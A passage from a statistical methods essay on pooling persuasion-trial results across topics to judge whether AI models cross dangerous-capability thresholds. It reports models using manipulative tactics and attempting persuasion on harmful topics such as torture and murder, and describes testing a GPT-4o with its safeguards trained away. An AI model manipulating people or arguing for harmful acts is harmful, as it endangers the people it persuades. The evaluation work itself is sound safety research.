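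Their account of health is plausible, but finance is the outlier for strengthened belief. The 17 per cent rate could mean that the finance cards were weak. It could also mean that people resist putting most of their money in one fund whatever they read, in which case getting 49 per cent of them to move was an achievement. A fourth group that saw neither cards nor chatbot would have helped to separate these explanations. Without it, any estimate of how much the effects vary will reflect the cards as well as the model.

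The control group explains less of the pattern for flipped beliefs. On policy, about 49 per cent of people under explicit steering changed sides, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the cards. The figures were about 65 and 35 per cent on finance, and 55 and 46 per cent on health. On this measure the model's own rate was highest in finance, so finance may well be a domain where Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive, though by less than an odds ratio of 4.76 suggests.

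Differences between countries also need careful interpretation. In 22 of 24 pairwise tests, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The researchers combined the conditions within each country for these tests, so the results show only that people in India strengthened beliefs, signed petitions or spent bonuses at different rates. Those rates could differ even if the AI raised them by the same amount in every country.

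When pooling results from the two ways of prompting the model, a test of capability should use the stronger version rather than average them, because a malicious user would choose whichever worked better. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its responses on policy with explicit steering and 8.8 per cent without it, yet the two versions often had similar effects on people. Their effects differed in health, where the model without explicit instructions did worse than the cards.

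### Which outcome, on which scale, and when

An average over topics also requires a common outcome, and persuasion can affect beliefs much more than behaviour. In the finance experiments, explicit steering nearly tripled the share of people who strengthened their belief. The share who asked to see a financial adviser went from 17 to 20 per cent (odds ratio 1.20, with an interval that includes 1). More people invested their bonus (62 per cent against 52), but this change was much smaller than the change in stated preference. In the health experiments, neither behaviour changed significantly. A framework that requires changes in both belief and behaviour, as Google's does, needs a separate estimate for each, because a large effect on one could otherwise hide a small effect on the other.

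Even after the outcome is chosen, the choice of scale changes how results compare. In the policy experiments, without explicit steering, petition signing rose from 33.6 to 38.8 per cent and donations rose from 12.1 to 14.6 per cent. Both effects have an odds ratio of about 1.25, but the first is a gain of 5.2 percentage points and the second a gain of 2.5. Percentage points are usually better for judging harm, because they give the number of extra people affected in every hundred, while odds ratios are often easier to transfer from a common behaviour to a rare one.

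Turning a rating into a yes-or-no outcome also introduces distortion. Under the DeepMind rule, a belief that starts at 90 counts as strengthened if it reaches 95, but one that starts at 60 has to reach 80, so a 5-point rise can count when a 19-point rise does not. Average differences on the original scale avoid this problem.

Researchers often try to make different scales comparable by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings. The result then depends on who took part. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points, or 1.19 standard deviations. The second figure is so large because they admitted only people whose starting belief was between 25 and 75, so the ratings varied little. With a standard deviation of 25, as in the invented trials, the same 13.6 points would be 0.54 standard deviations.

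Results that share a unit can't always be averaged. In the 2026 contests, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on attitudes and by 14.7 points on donations to Save the Children. The donation figure is a percentage of a £1 bonus, so it means about 15 pence more per person. Its average with the attitude result would be meaningless.

The verdict also depends on when the effect is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The immediate effect would cross a threshold of 10 points, but the later one would fall far short. The immediate figure is the relevant one for a fraudster who needs a bank transfer the same afternoon, but it is much too high for a campaign that starts months before an election.

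### Refusals and topics nobody can test

Nobody has measured the effect of persuasion on some topics, and these tend to be the most dangerous ones. One reason is that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial of incitement to murder, even if the researchers plan to reverse the effect afterwards. Costello and colleagues could promote conspiracy theories to volunteers because they could also undo the damage. A second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment it left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start.

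The other reason is that models sometimes refuse. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often, in a study that tested only willingness to persuade and did not involve the public. They wrote 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as torture and human trafficking. The model under test was asked to persuade another AI playing a sceptical person, and a further model judged whether each message was a real attempt. Its judgements matched those of human raters 84 per cent of the time.

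Every model would argue for the harmless topics. On the harmful ones, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 48 per cent for mass murder to 91 per cent for torture, although it always refused when asked directly for help with harmful acts. By February 2026, Kowal and colleagues found rates near zero for the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade about 90 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they let Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer before answering, its rate fell to about 25 per cent. Which topics are missing from a trial can therefore depend on the model's reasoning setting as well as on the model.

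What should an evaluator do with the refusals? One of the conspiracy experiments shows how much turns on this. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a theory using only accurate claims. In 85.2 per cent of conversations it did as instructed. In the rest it failed to make the case, often arguing against the theory instead, and belief *fell* by 14.4 points. Across all conversations, belief rose by 4.55 points. The average for the cooperative conversations follows from these figures:

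(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

The next table compares this experiment with the invented data, assuming the model refuses topic J. For the row that counts refusals as measured, we also assume that the model argues the opposite side of J and moves people 13 points the wrong way.

| Treatment of refusals | What the average estimates | Invented topics | GPT-4o on conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
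| Dropped | Effect when the model cooperates | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Scored as zero | Effect if refusals leave people unmoved | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Counted as measured | Effect of giving the model the instruction | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Removed before testing | Effect for a user who gets round the restriction | 5.0 | 11.9 |

The 11.9 in the last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the same model was allowed to invent evidence. All the conspiracy figures are before-and-after changes, because the researchers had no control group without persuasion. They relied instead on earlier work in which people who chatted about something unrelated barely changed their minds.

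Dropping refusals is the hardest of these to defend. Whether a model cooperates can depend on the theory and on what the participant writes, so the remaining conversations are no longer a random selection. Dropping refusals can also penalise caution. If the model in the invented example refused topics A and B, where its effects were smallest, the average over the other eight would rise from 5 to 5.9, and the developer would get a worse score for making the model more restrained. Costello and colleagues partly corrected for selection by working out which conversations would have been cooperative under the opposite instruction and comparing like with like.

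Medical researchers face this problem when patients stop taking a drug halfway through a trial. Guidance from ICH (2020), the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, explains how to define the effect in such cases. A summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists the main strategies. Counting every conversation as it happened corresponds to the "treatment policy" strategy, and testing without safeguards to the "hypothetical" one. ICH training material distinguishes events such as stopping a drug from data lost because a patient left the study. Under that distinction, the evaluator has to decide how to handle refusals when defining the effect, while forbidden topics are missing data.

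For a capability threshold, it is usually right to remove a model's safeguards before testing, because Google defines its critical level for a model without them and attackers look for ways round them. Removing them is feasible. Kowal and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away, and its refusals on harmful topics fell from between 9 and 39 per cent to between 0 and 2 per cent. Retraining might also change how persuasive a model is, but it made little difference in the conspiracy experiments. The altered GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points and the standard one by 11.9, a difference that was not significant, and both cooperated 97 per cent of the time.

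For GPT-5.2, the choice of what to estimate would decide the verdict. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it cooperated in only 21.4 per cent of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. The fall is excellent news about what happens when someone gives GPT-5.2 that instruction. But a model that can lower belief by 14 points is clearly persuasive, and an average that keeps the minus sign would treat this result as negative persuasive ability.

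None of this helps with topics that evaluators are not allowed to test on people, because there is no measurement to keep or drop. Evaluators can only extrapolate from milder topics, without knowing whether the estimate will be too high or too low. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects among people who initially disagreed, 15.2 points compared with 9.4 overall, so opposition alone does not protect people from being persuaded. But disagreeing with a tax is very different from being horrified by a killing. Multiplying a model's attempt rate on extreme topics by its measured effect on ordinary ones would assume that it is as persuasive about murder as it is about the pension age.

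## Pooling the topics into an average

The trials yield one estimate per topic. Pooling combines these estimates into a weighted mean, called the pooled average, with an interval around it. For the ten invented topics, every method below gives a pooled average of 5 points, but the width of the interval differs between methods. The width matters for a safety verdict because an evaluator can rule out a 10-point average only if the upper end of the interval is below 10.

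### If every topic had the same effect

The simplest method, the common-effect model, assumes that the AI's true effect is identical on all topics. The estimates then differ only by chance, so the precise ones should count for more. Each gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error (SE):

weight = 1 / SE²

pooled average = sum of (weight × estimate) / sum of weights

standard error of the pooled average = √(1 / sum of weights)

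Statisticians call these inverse-variance weights. If the assumption holds, no other weights give a smaller standard error.

In the invented data every standard error is 3, so every weight is 1/9 and the pooled average is the ordinary mean, 5. Its standard error is √(9/10), or 0.95, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.1 to 6.9. A single trial of all 2,780 people on one topic would also have a standard error of 0.95. The common-effect model treats the ten trials as one big trial, so its interval doesn't account for the possibility that ten other topics would have given a different average.

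### If each topic has its own effect

The random-effects model drops the assumption of a single true effect. It splits each estimate into three parts:

estimate = average effect + the topic's own deviation + chance error

The deviations have a standard deviation of tau, the between-topic spread. The analyst sees only the estimates, in which deviations and chance errors are mixed, and has to work out how much of the variation is real. The most common way of doing this comes from the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, who published it in 1986. When all the standard errors are equal it is a subtraction:

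1. Square each estimate's distance from the mean of 5. The squares are 16, 9, 4, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1, 9 and 64, which add up to 108.
2. Divide by 9, one less than the number of topics, to get the observed variance, 12.
3. Subtract the variance that chance error alone would produce, 3² = 9.

The remainder is tau-squared, 3, so tau is about 1.7 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the analyst sets tau-squared to zero.

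When the standard errors differ, the calculation uses the common-effect weights. With Q for the weighted sum of squared distances from the common-effect average, and k for the number of topics,

tau² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of weights − sum of squared weights / sum of weights)

For the ten topics Q is 108/9 = 12 and the denominator is 10/9 − 1/9 = 1, which again gives 3.

The analyst then adds tau² to each trial's variance, so each weight becomes 1 / (tau² + SE²), which is 1/12 here. The standard error of the average becomes √(12/10), or 1.10.

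The random-effects weights matter more when trials differ in size. Suppose the evaluator had assigned ten times as many people to topic J and got the same ten estimates. J's squared standard error would fall from 9 to 0.9, and a common-effect analysis would give J 53 per cent of the total weight. The pooled average would rise from 5 to 8.8, even though the AI was no more persuasive on any topic. A random-effects analysis gives J much less weight, because even a very precise result on J covers only one topic.

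The size of the reduction depends on the estimate of tau-squared. In this altered example the DerSimonian-Laird formula gives 24.9, while restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which many statisticians now prefer, gives 12.2. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate is higher because the formula measures distances from the common-effect average, which has moved to 8.8, far from the other nine topics. REML recalculates the average and the weights with tau-squared included, and repeats this until the figures stop changing. The pooled averages are close, at 5.2 for DerSimonian-Laird and 5.5 for REML, but their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.4.

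"Restricted" refers to a correction for having estimated the average from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood would divide the original 108 by 10 instead of 9, giving a tau-squared of 1.8. REML gives 3, the same as DerSimonian-Laird. The two methods agree whenever the trials are equally precise and the estimate is above zero.

DerSimonian-Laird gave the higher estimate of tau-squared here, though it is usually criticized for underestimating it. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that the method tends to produce low estimates, and therefore intervals that are too narrow, when there are fewer than about ten studies or the studies differ widely. REML helps with this, but no formula can estimate the spread between topics well from only a handful of them.

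### An interval for few topics

The ordinary random-effects interval is the pooled average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.9 to 7.1 for the invented data. The formula assumes tau-squared is exactly 3, although 3 is an estimate from ten noisy numbers.

Hartung and Knapp, and separately Sidik and Jonkman, worked out an interval that allows for this uncertainty. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval (Hartung-Knapp for short) replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which depends on the number of topics. It is 2.26 for ten topics, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. The method also calculates the standard error from the scatter of the estimates:

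SE² = sum of (weight × (estimate − pooled average)²) / ((k − 1) × sum of weights)

For the ten topics this is (108/12) / (9 × 10/12) = 1.2, so the standard error is again 1.10. The interval is 5 ± 2.26 × 1.10, or 2.5 to 7.5.

*A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert and Jackson, 2019) shows that the method is equivalent to a simple weighted regression. When the trials are equally precise, the method gives the standard confidence interval for the mean of ten numbers.

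| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.95 | 1.96 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| Random effects, ordinary interval | 1.10 | 1.96 | 2.9 to 7.1 |
| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 1.10 | 2.26 | 2.5 to 7.5 |

All three upper ends are well below 10, so an evaluator whose rule was about the average could clear this model using any of these methods. If the threshold were 7, only the common-effect analysis would clear it.

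The evidence for the wider interval comes mainly from simulation. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, generated 10,000 sets of trials for each of many scenarios. The true average effect was always zero, so a 5 per cent test should have given a false positive in 5 per cent of sets. With three trials of equal size whose true effects varied, the ordinary method gave one in 5.9 to 17.5 per cent of sets, depending mainly on how much the effects varied. Hartung-Knapp stayed between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent. With ten such trials, the ordinary method's rate fell to between 5.6 and 8.8 per cent. When one trial was ten times the size of the others, Hartung-Knapp's error rate sometimes doubled to about 10 per cent.

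The choice often matters. IntHout and her co-authors reanalysed 689 sets of medical trials from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Of the 315 pooled results that were significant by the ordinary method, 79 were not by Hartung-Knapp. One of their examples pools five trials of zinc for the common cold. The ordinary interval for the change in symptoms ran from −0.77 to −0.02 standard deviations, which suggests a benefit. The Hartung-Knapp interval ran from −1.02 to 0.24, which includes zero.

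Medical researchers worry that a narrow interval will lead them to approve a useless drug. In a safety evaluation, the more serious mistake is an upper limit that is too low, because it can lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model.

Hartung-Knapp has its own weakness. Its interval can be too narrow when the estimates agree by luck, as they do if we drop topic J. The remaining nine estimates average 4.1 and have a variance of 4.6, about half of what chance error alone should produce. The estimate of tau-squared is therefore zero, and the Hartung-Knapp interval, 2.5 to 5.8, is narrower than the common-effect interval, 2.2 to 6.1. The European Food Safety Authority acknowledged this criticism when it used the method in *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, and ran sensitivity analyses as a check.

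A simple repair is to keep the larger multiplier but never let the standard error fall below the ordinary one. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) examine this version in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*. For the nine topics, it gives an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend also reporting the more conventional results. The modified version is the better default for clearing a model, because chance agreement between a few topics should not make the estimate look more precise.

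### Why the choice of topics belongs in the margin of error

All of this assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the topics tested. That requires treating the topics as a sample, which researchers in other fields were slow to accept. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments on language that tested a few dozen words on many people and then drew conclusions about words in general. The analyses treated the people as a sample but the words as the whole language. Ten years later Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs made a similar case about persuasion research, where an experimenter might compare one emotional message with one factual message and announce a finding about emotional messages, even though any other difference between the two texts could explain the result.

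Judd, Westfall and Kenny returned to the problem in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). One of their examples is research on implicit attitudes, in which participants see photographs of Black and white people. The photographs represent a much larger set of possible ones, but researchers seldom account for this in their analysis. Treating stimuli as a random factor means counting the chance selection of photographs, words or topics as a source of error, along with the chance selection of people.

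AI evaluators have the same choice. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population.

For persuasion trials, a short derivation shows how much the choice of topics contributes. Each estimate varies around the overall average for two independent reasons, the topic's deviation (variance tau²) and chance error (variance SE²). The variances add, and averaging k independent estimates divides the total by k:

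variance of the average = (tau² + SE²) / k

Recruiting more people per topic shrinks SE² but does not change tau², so the standard error of the average cannot fall below tau/√k, however many people take part.

| Design | Total people | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics, 278 people each | 2,780 | 1.10 |
| 10 topics, 1,112 people each | 11,120 | 0.72 |
| 10 topics, unlimited people | unlimited | 0.55 |
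| 40 topics, 278 people each | 11,120 | 0.55 |
| 40 topics, about 70 people each | about 2,780 | 0.99 |

All these figures use a tau of √3. Testing forty topics with 278 people each gives as precise an average as testing ten topics with every adult on Earth.

The last row shows that extra topics can help even without extra people. If N people are divided equally among k topics, and then equally between treatment and control, the formula becomes

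variance of the average = tau²/k + 4 × SD²/N

where SD is the standard deviation of individual ratings. The number of topics appears only in the first term, so spreading the same people over more topics never makes the average less precise. It does make each topic's own estimate much noisier, which is a serious cost if the verdict depends on single topics. Every additional topic also needs a position, a control condition and an ethics review.

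The opposite design, which tests one topic on many people, can give a precise but misleading estimate of the average over all topics. With 139 people per group, a randomly chosen topic's 95 per cent interval would contain that average about 91 per cent of the time. With 1,250 per group, the interval would be a third as wide and would contain the average about 67 per cent of the time.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* provides a real example of the two terms. Its researchers pooled estimates for each AI model separately on two issues, immigration and the minimum wage. Claude's average effect on a yes-or-no outcome was similar on both, 0.193 on immigration and 0.167 on the minimum wage, but the standard errors were 0.121 and 0.014. Tau-squared was 0.029 on immigration and zero on the minimum wage. The immigration figure appears to average only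 two estimates, since √(0.029/2) is 0.120, close to the reported standard error. Its published interval, −0.045 to 0.431, uses the ordinary multiplier of 1.96. If there were two estimates, the Hartung-Knapp multiplier would be 12.7, and the interval would be too wide to be informative.

Some statistical models include topics but still leave out tau. For each of its six outcomes, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used a mixed model with a random intercept for issue. The random intercept lets the number of people who sign a petition without persuasion vary by issue, but the model would need a random slope to let the AI's effect on signing vary too. The standard errors therefore leave out variation in the effect across issues. The paper also repeated the analysis with each issue removed in turn, which is a good way to find out whether one issue drives the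 result but does not widen the interval.

A random-effects analysis does not make the topics a random sample. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) used ten issues chosen because an earlier experiment had shown that people held moderate views on them and could be measurably persuaded. This was a sensible way to compare AI models of different sizes, but a random-effects interval for those ten issues would describe issues picked for being persuadable, and no formula could make it apply to political issues in general.

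If evaluators draw topics at random, they can use either of two approaches that Clifford and Rainey describe. The first is an estimator of the typical effect that is unbiased because of the design. The second is a hierarchical model that also describes how the effects vary. On the invented data, where the trials are the same size, a simple mean and a random-effects average give the same number. When trials differ in size, the simple mean is safer if the evaluator suspects that the AI is more persuasive on the topics with more participants, because weighting by precision would then skew the average.

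### Three domains and a very wide interval

The Gemini 3 Pro results of Akbulut and colleagues are an example of having very few units to pool, in this case three domains. For flipped beliefs, the odds ratios comparing explicit steering with the cards were 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) in public policy, 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) in finance and 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) in health. The researchers did not pool the domains, so the calculation that follows is new and based on their published figures.

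Odds ratios need a logarithmic scale, on which doubling and halving the odds are steps of equal size. The natural logarithms of the three odds ratios are 0.74, 1.24 and 0.35. Each standard error is the distance between the logarithms of the interval's two ends, divided by 3.92 (twice 1.96). The standard errors are 0.126, 0.137 and 0.127. Q is 22.4, where chance alone would give about 2. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau-squared is 0.17, and the REML estimate is 0.18. After pooling, exponentiating converts the results back into odds ratios.

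| Analysis | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 2.12 | 1.83 to 2.46 |
| Average of these three domains only | 2.17 | 1.88 to 2.52 |
| Random effects, ordinary interval | 2.17 | 1.32 to 3.55 |
| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 2.17 | 0.72 to 6.5 |

The Hartung-Knapp interval includes 1, even though the chatbot clearly beat the cards in all three domains. The interval is for the average over a wider population of domains, and a sample of three gives little information about how much domains differ. If the other domains resemble health more than finance, the true average could be much lower.

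About 3,000 people contributed to these odds ratios, but adding more would barely narrow the interval. The standard error of the average log odds ratio is 0.25, and with unlimited participants it would still be tau/√3 = 0.24. Most of the interval's width comes from the multiplier of 4.30. Twelve domains with the same spread and precision would narrow the Hartung-Knapp interval to about 1.6 to 2.9.

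The three domains are also doubtful as a sample of any wider set. Google DeepMind chose them because they were high-stakes uses of AI, and part of the spread between them probably comes from the cards. If an evaluator cares only about these three domains, the second row of the table is the right one, and it omits tau because no other domains are in question.

The verdict could depend on this decision. If the threshold were an odds ratio of 3, the interval for the average of the three domains would be entirely below it, while both random-effects intervals would extend above it. The finance estimate alone is above 3.

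Akbulut and colleagues prefer a detailed profile of a model's manipulation to "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". They are right when there are three domains and the effects differ this much, and an evaluator should report each one. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues the opposite for medicine, because declining to pool very different studies does not remove the differences and can leave readers with a more subjective summary. That argument gets stronger as the number of topics grows, since readers can weigh up three odds ratios by eye but can't reliably do so with forty.

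### When estimates share people

The formulas so far assume that chance errors in different estimates are independent. This is true of the invented trials, because nobody took part in more than one, but not of many real studies.

Akbulut and colleagues compared two chatbot conditions with the same group of card readers. If the card readers in one domain happened to be stubborn, both chatbots would look better. For flipped beliefs on public policy, the published counts imply a correlation of about 0.52 between the errors in the two log odds ratios. An analyst who averaged the two as if they were independent would get a standard error of 0.090 instead of the correct 0.111. The analyst can include the correlation in the calculation, merge the two chatbot groups, or use only one of them. Using only one is usually best for a test of capability, because the evaluator wants the stronger version.

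Sharing a control group across topics is riskier. To save money, an evaluator might recruit a single control group of 139 people and have each of them rate all ten topics. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so a control group with too many of them would make the AI look less persuasive on every topic. Because this error shifts all ten estimates together, it does not widen the spread between them, and a random-effects analysis cannot detect it.

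Each control average has a variance of 25²/139 = 4.5. If a person's ratings on different topics correlate at 0.2, any two control averages have a covariance of 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. For the same ten estimates, the true variance of the pooled average is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the standard error is 1.45 instead of 1.10. Adding more topics does not reduce the extra 0.9.

Measuring several outcomes per person causes a similar problem. Each of DeepMind's participants contributed one belief outcome and two behavioural ones. Four outcome measures in three domains give twelve odds ratios for each chatbot condition, but pooling them as independent results would count most people three times and average beliefs with behaviour. The simplest solution is to pool each outcome separately, as the petition researchers did with their six outcomes.

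*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) followed a stricter rule and took only one effect from each experiment, but its data still include separate experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the same paper. The two experiments had different participants, so their chance errors are independent, but they may share wording, issues and procedures that push their true effects in the same direction. Adding a level for each source paper to the statistical model can account for this.

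### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A random-effects model is a hierarchical model with two levels, people within topics, but real studies often have more. DeepMind's policy experiments grouped people by issue, with three issues in each of three countries, and policy was one of three domains. A hierarchical model with more levels can estimate the spread at every level together, using individual responses instead of one summary per topic. It also uses data from the other topics to inform each topic's estimate, which matters for judging single topics.

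Many analysts fit such models with Bayesian methods. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The calculation averages over all plausible values of tau instead of using a single estimate, so the uncertainty in the pooled average includes the uncertainty about tau.

We can reanalyse the ten topics with a prior that favours no value of the average and a half-normal prior on tau with a scale of 5 points. A half-normal is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, and this one puts 95 per cent of its probability on values of tau below about 10. The 95 per cent posterior interval for the average is 2.6 to 7.4, almost the same as the Hartung-Knapp interval. The posterior also gives probabilities that a framework can use directly. The average has about a 5 per cent chance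 of exceeding 7 and a less than 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding 10.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, provides software and guidance for analyses of this kind. Its examples are tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, but its argument about thresholds also applies to persuasion. If a framework sets a limit of 25 per cent correct answers, a bare score gives no basis for calling a model at 24.9 per cent harmless and one at 25.1 per cent risky. The researchers therefore recommend rules based on probability.

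In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and about 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Counting every question equally gives about 78 per cent, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that covers both. A persuasion evaluator who pooled all participants without regard to topic would mistakenly let one topic dominate the overall score whenever it had far more people than the rest.

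The example also shows that a narrow prior can be risky when averaging over a few domains. For the spread between domains, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which puts 95 per cent probability on a spread below about 0.2. The two domain scores were 1.8 apart on that scale. The prior had little effect on the scores because each domain had thousands of answers, but it can strongly affect an average over a few domains. Applied to DeepMind's three odds ratios, the same prior on tau gives an interval of about 1.6 to 2.9 for the pooled odds ratio, while a prior with a scale of 0.5 gives about 1.1 to 4.2. With a threshold of 3, an evaluator would clear the model only under the narrow prior. With so few domains, an evaluator should choose a prior that allows for large differences and show how the result changes under others.

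Another of their recommendations is unsuitable for safety verdicts. They say to treat two models as equivalent if the narrower posterior interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But a small, noisy study produces a wide interval, which can easily contain the other. By this rule, a developer could show that a new model was no more persuasive than the old one by testing it on very few people. A sound claim of equivalence requires the interval for the *difference* between the models to lie within a set margin, such as 2 points.

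Later work has applied the HiBayES software to other evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with simpler methods, including a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied whether evaluators could end a test early without changing its conclusions, and used a hierarchical random-effects model to pool the comparisons into one estimate.

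For equal trials on ten or more topics, a hierarchical Bayesian model with a reasonable prior will usually give much the same average and interval as the Hartung-Knapp method. Outsiders can check the Hartung-Knapp result more easily, since they need only the estimates and standard errors. The Bayesian model is worth the extra work when people, issues, countries and outcomes overlap in ways that one row per topic cannot represent.

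## Measuring how much topics differ

Two models can have the same pooled average of 5 points and pose different risks. One might move people by 5 points on every topic, while the other moves them by 10 points on half the topics and not at all on the rest. Statisticians call this variation in true effects heterogeneity. They usually describe it with four statistics: Cochran's Q, I-squared, tau and the prediction interval. Readers often mistake one for another. Only tau and the prediction interval are in points, so only they can be compared with a threshold.

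### Separating real differences from noise

The ten invented estimates run from 1 to 13 points, a span of 12. Ten estimates with a standard error (SE) of 3 would typically span about 9 points by chance, even if the AI's true effect were 5 on every topic.

Cochran's Q compares the scatter of the estimates with the scatter that chance would produce. It is the weighted sum of squared distances used to estimate tau-squared, and for the ten topics it is 108/9 = 12. If all topics shared one true effect, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom, which is the number of topics minus one, or 9 here. Chance alone gives a Q of 12 or more about 21 per cent of the time (p = 0.21), so the result is not statistically significant. Topic J contributes 7.1 of the 12. Recalculated without it, Q would be 4.1 on 8 degrees of freedom, less than chance alone usually produces.

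I-squared is the share of Q that exceeds its chance value. With k for the number of topics,

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = (12 − 9) / 12 = 25 per cent

If Q is below k − 1, the analyst sets I-squared to zero. An I-squared of 25 per cent means that about a quarter of the variation between the estimates comes from real differences between topics and the rest from chance error.

The estimate of tau for these data was 1.7 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and that standard deviation, about two thirds of topics have a true effect between 3.3 and 6.7 points.

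### Why I-squared is not an amount of variation

When all trials are equally precise, I-squared can also be written as

I² = tau² / (tau² + SE²)

I-squared has the standard error in its denominator, so it depends on the size of the trials as well as on how much the topics differ. The next table keeps tau at 1.7 points and changes only the number of participants.

| People per group, per topic | Standard error | Tau | I-squared |
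|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 3 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 313 | 2 | 1.7 | 43% |
| 1,250 | 1 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 92% |

A common rule of thumb calls an I-squared of 25 per cent low and one of 75 per cent high. By that rule, this model's effects would go from consistent to highly inconsistent because the evaluator recruited nine times as many people. Developers who ran large, careful trials would therefore seem to have less consistent models than developers who ran small trials.

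I-squared is still useful for one purpose, which is judging how far to trust the ranking of the topics. At 25 per cent, most of the measured difference between topic A and topic J is probably noise, while at 92 per cent nearly all of it would be real.

### What a non-significant Q leaves open

A p-value of 0.21 from ten small trials does not show that the effect was similar on all topics, because the Q test can easily miss real variation in trials this small. If the true tau were 1.7 points, Q would reach significance only about 18 per cent of the time. If tau were 3, about 95 per cent of topics would have effects between −1 and 11, and the test would still miss the variation half the time. Tau would have to be about 4.4 points for an 80 per cent chance of detection. If the standard error on each topic were only 1 point, the test would detect a tau of 1.7 about 90 per cent of the time.

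Some analysts use the common-effect model unless Q is significant, and only then switch to random effects. With small trials, this usually leads to the common-effect model's narrower interval, even when the topics differ. It is better to choose random effects beforehand, because the reason for using them, to generalise to other topics, does not depend on the data.

### How uncertain tau is

Tau is itself an estimate, and with ten topics it is a poor one. The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for it. The analyst tries out different values of tau-squared, recalculates Q with each value added to the chance variance, and keeps the values that make Q neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For the ten topics the recalculated Q is

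108 / (9 + tau²)

With 9 degrees of freedom, 95 per cent of chance values lie between 2.70 and 19.02. A tau-squared of zero gives 12, which is inside that range, so the interval for tau-squared includes zero. Larger values of tau-squared lower the result, which reaches 2.70 when tau-squared is 31. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 0 to 31 for tau-squared and 0 to 5.6 points for tau. The interval for I-squared is 0 to 77 per cent, which includes values that the rule of thumb calls low and values it calls high.

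The following table shows how other designs would do, supposing that each again produced an estimated tau of 1.7.

| Design | Total people | 95% interval for tau (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics, 278 people each | 2,780 | 0 to 5.6 |
| 40 topics, about 70 people each | about 2,780 | 0 to 5.3 |
| 10 topics, 1,112 people each | 11,120 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
| 40 topics, 278 people each | 11,120 | 0 to 3.3 |
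| 10 topics, unlimited people | unlimited | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| 40 topics, 1,112 people each | 44,480 | 1.1 to 2.5 |

For a fixed number of people, spreading them over more topics never makes the average less precise, but it can make the estimate of tau less precise, because noise hides the differences between topics when the trials are too small. The estimate of tau-squared is most precise when each trial's standard error is about as large as tau. Of the two designs with 11,120 people, the one with more topics has the lower upper limit, which is the limit that matters for clearing a model.

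### The range for a new topic

A prediction interval estimates where the true effect on a new topic of the same kind will lie. It combines two sources of uncertainty, the spread between topics and the error in the pooled average:

prediction interval = pooled average ± t × √(tau² + SE²)

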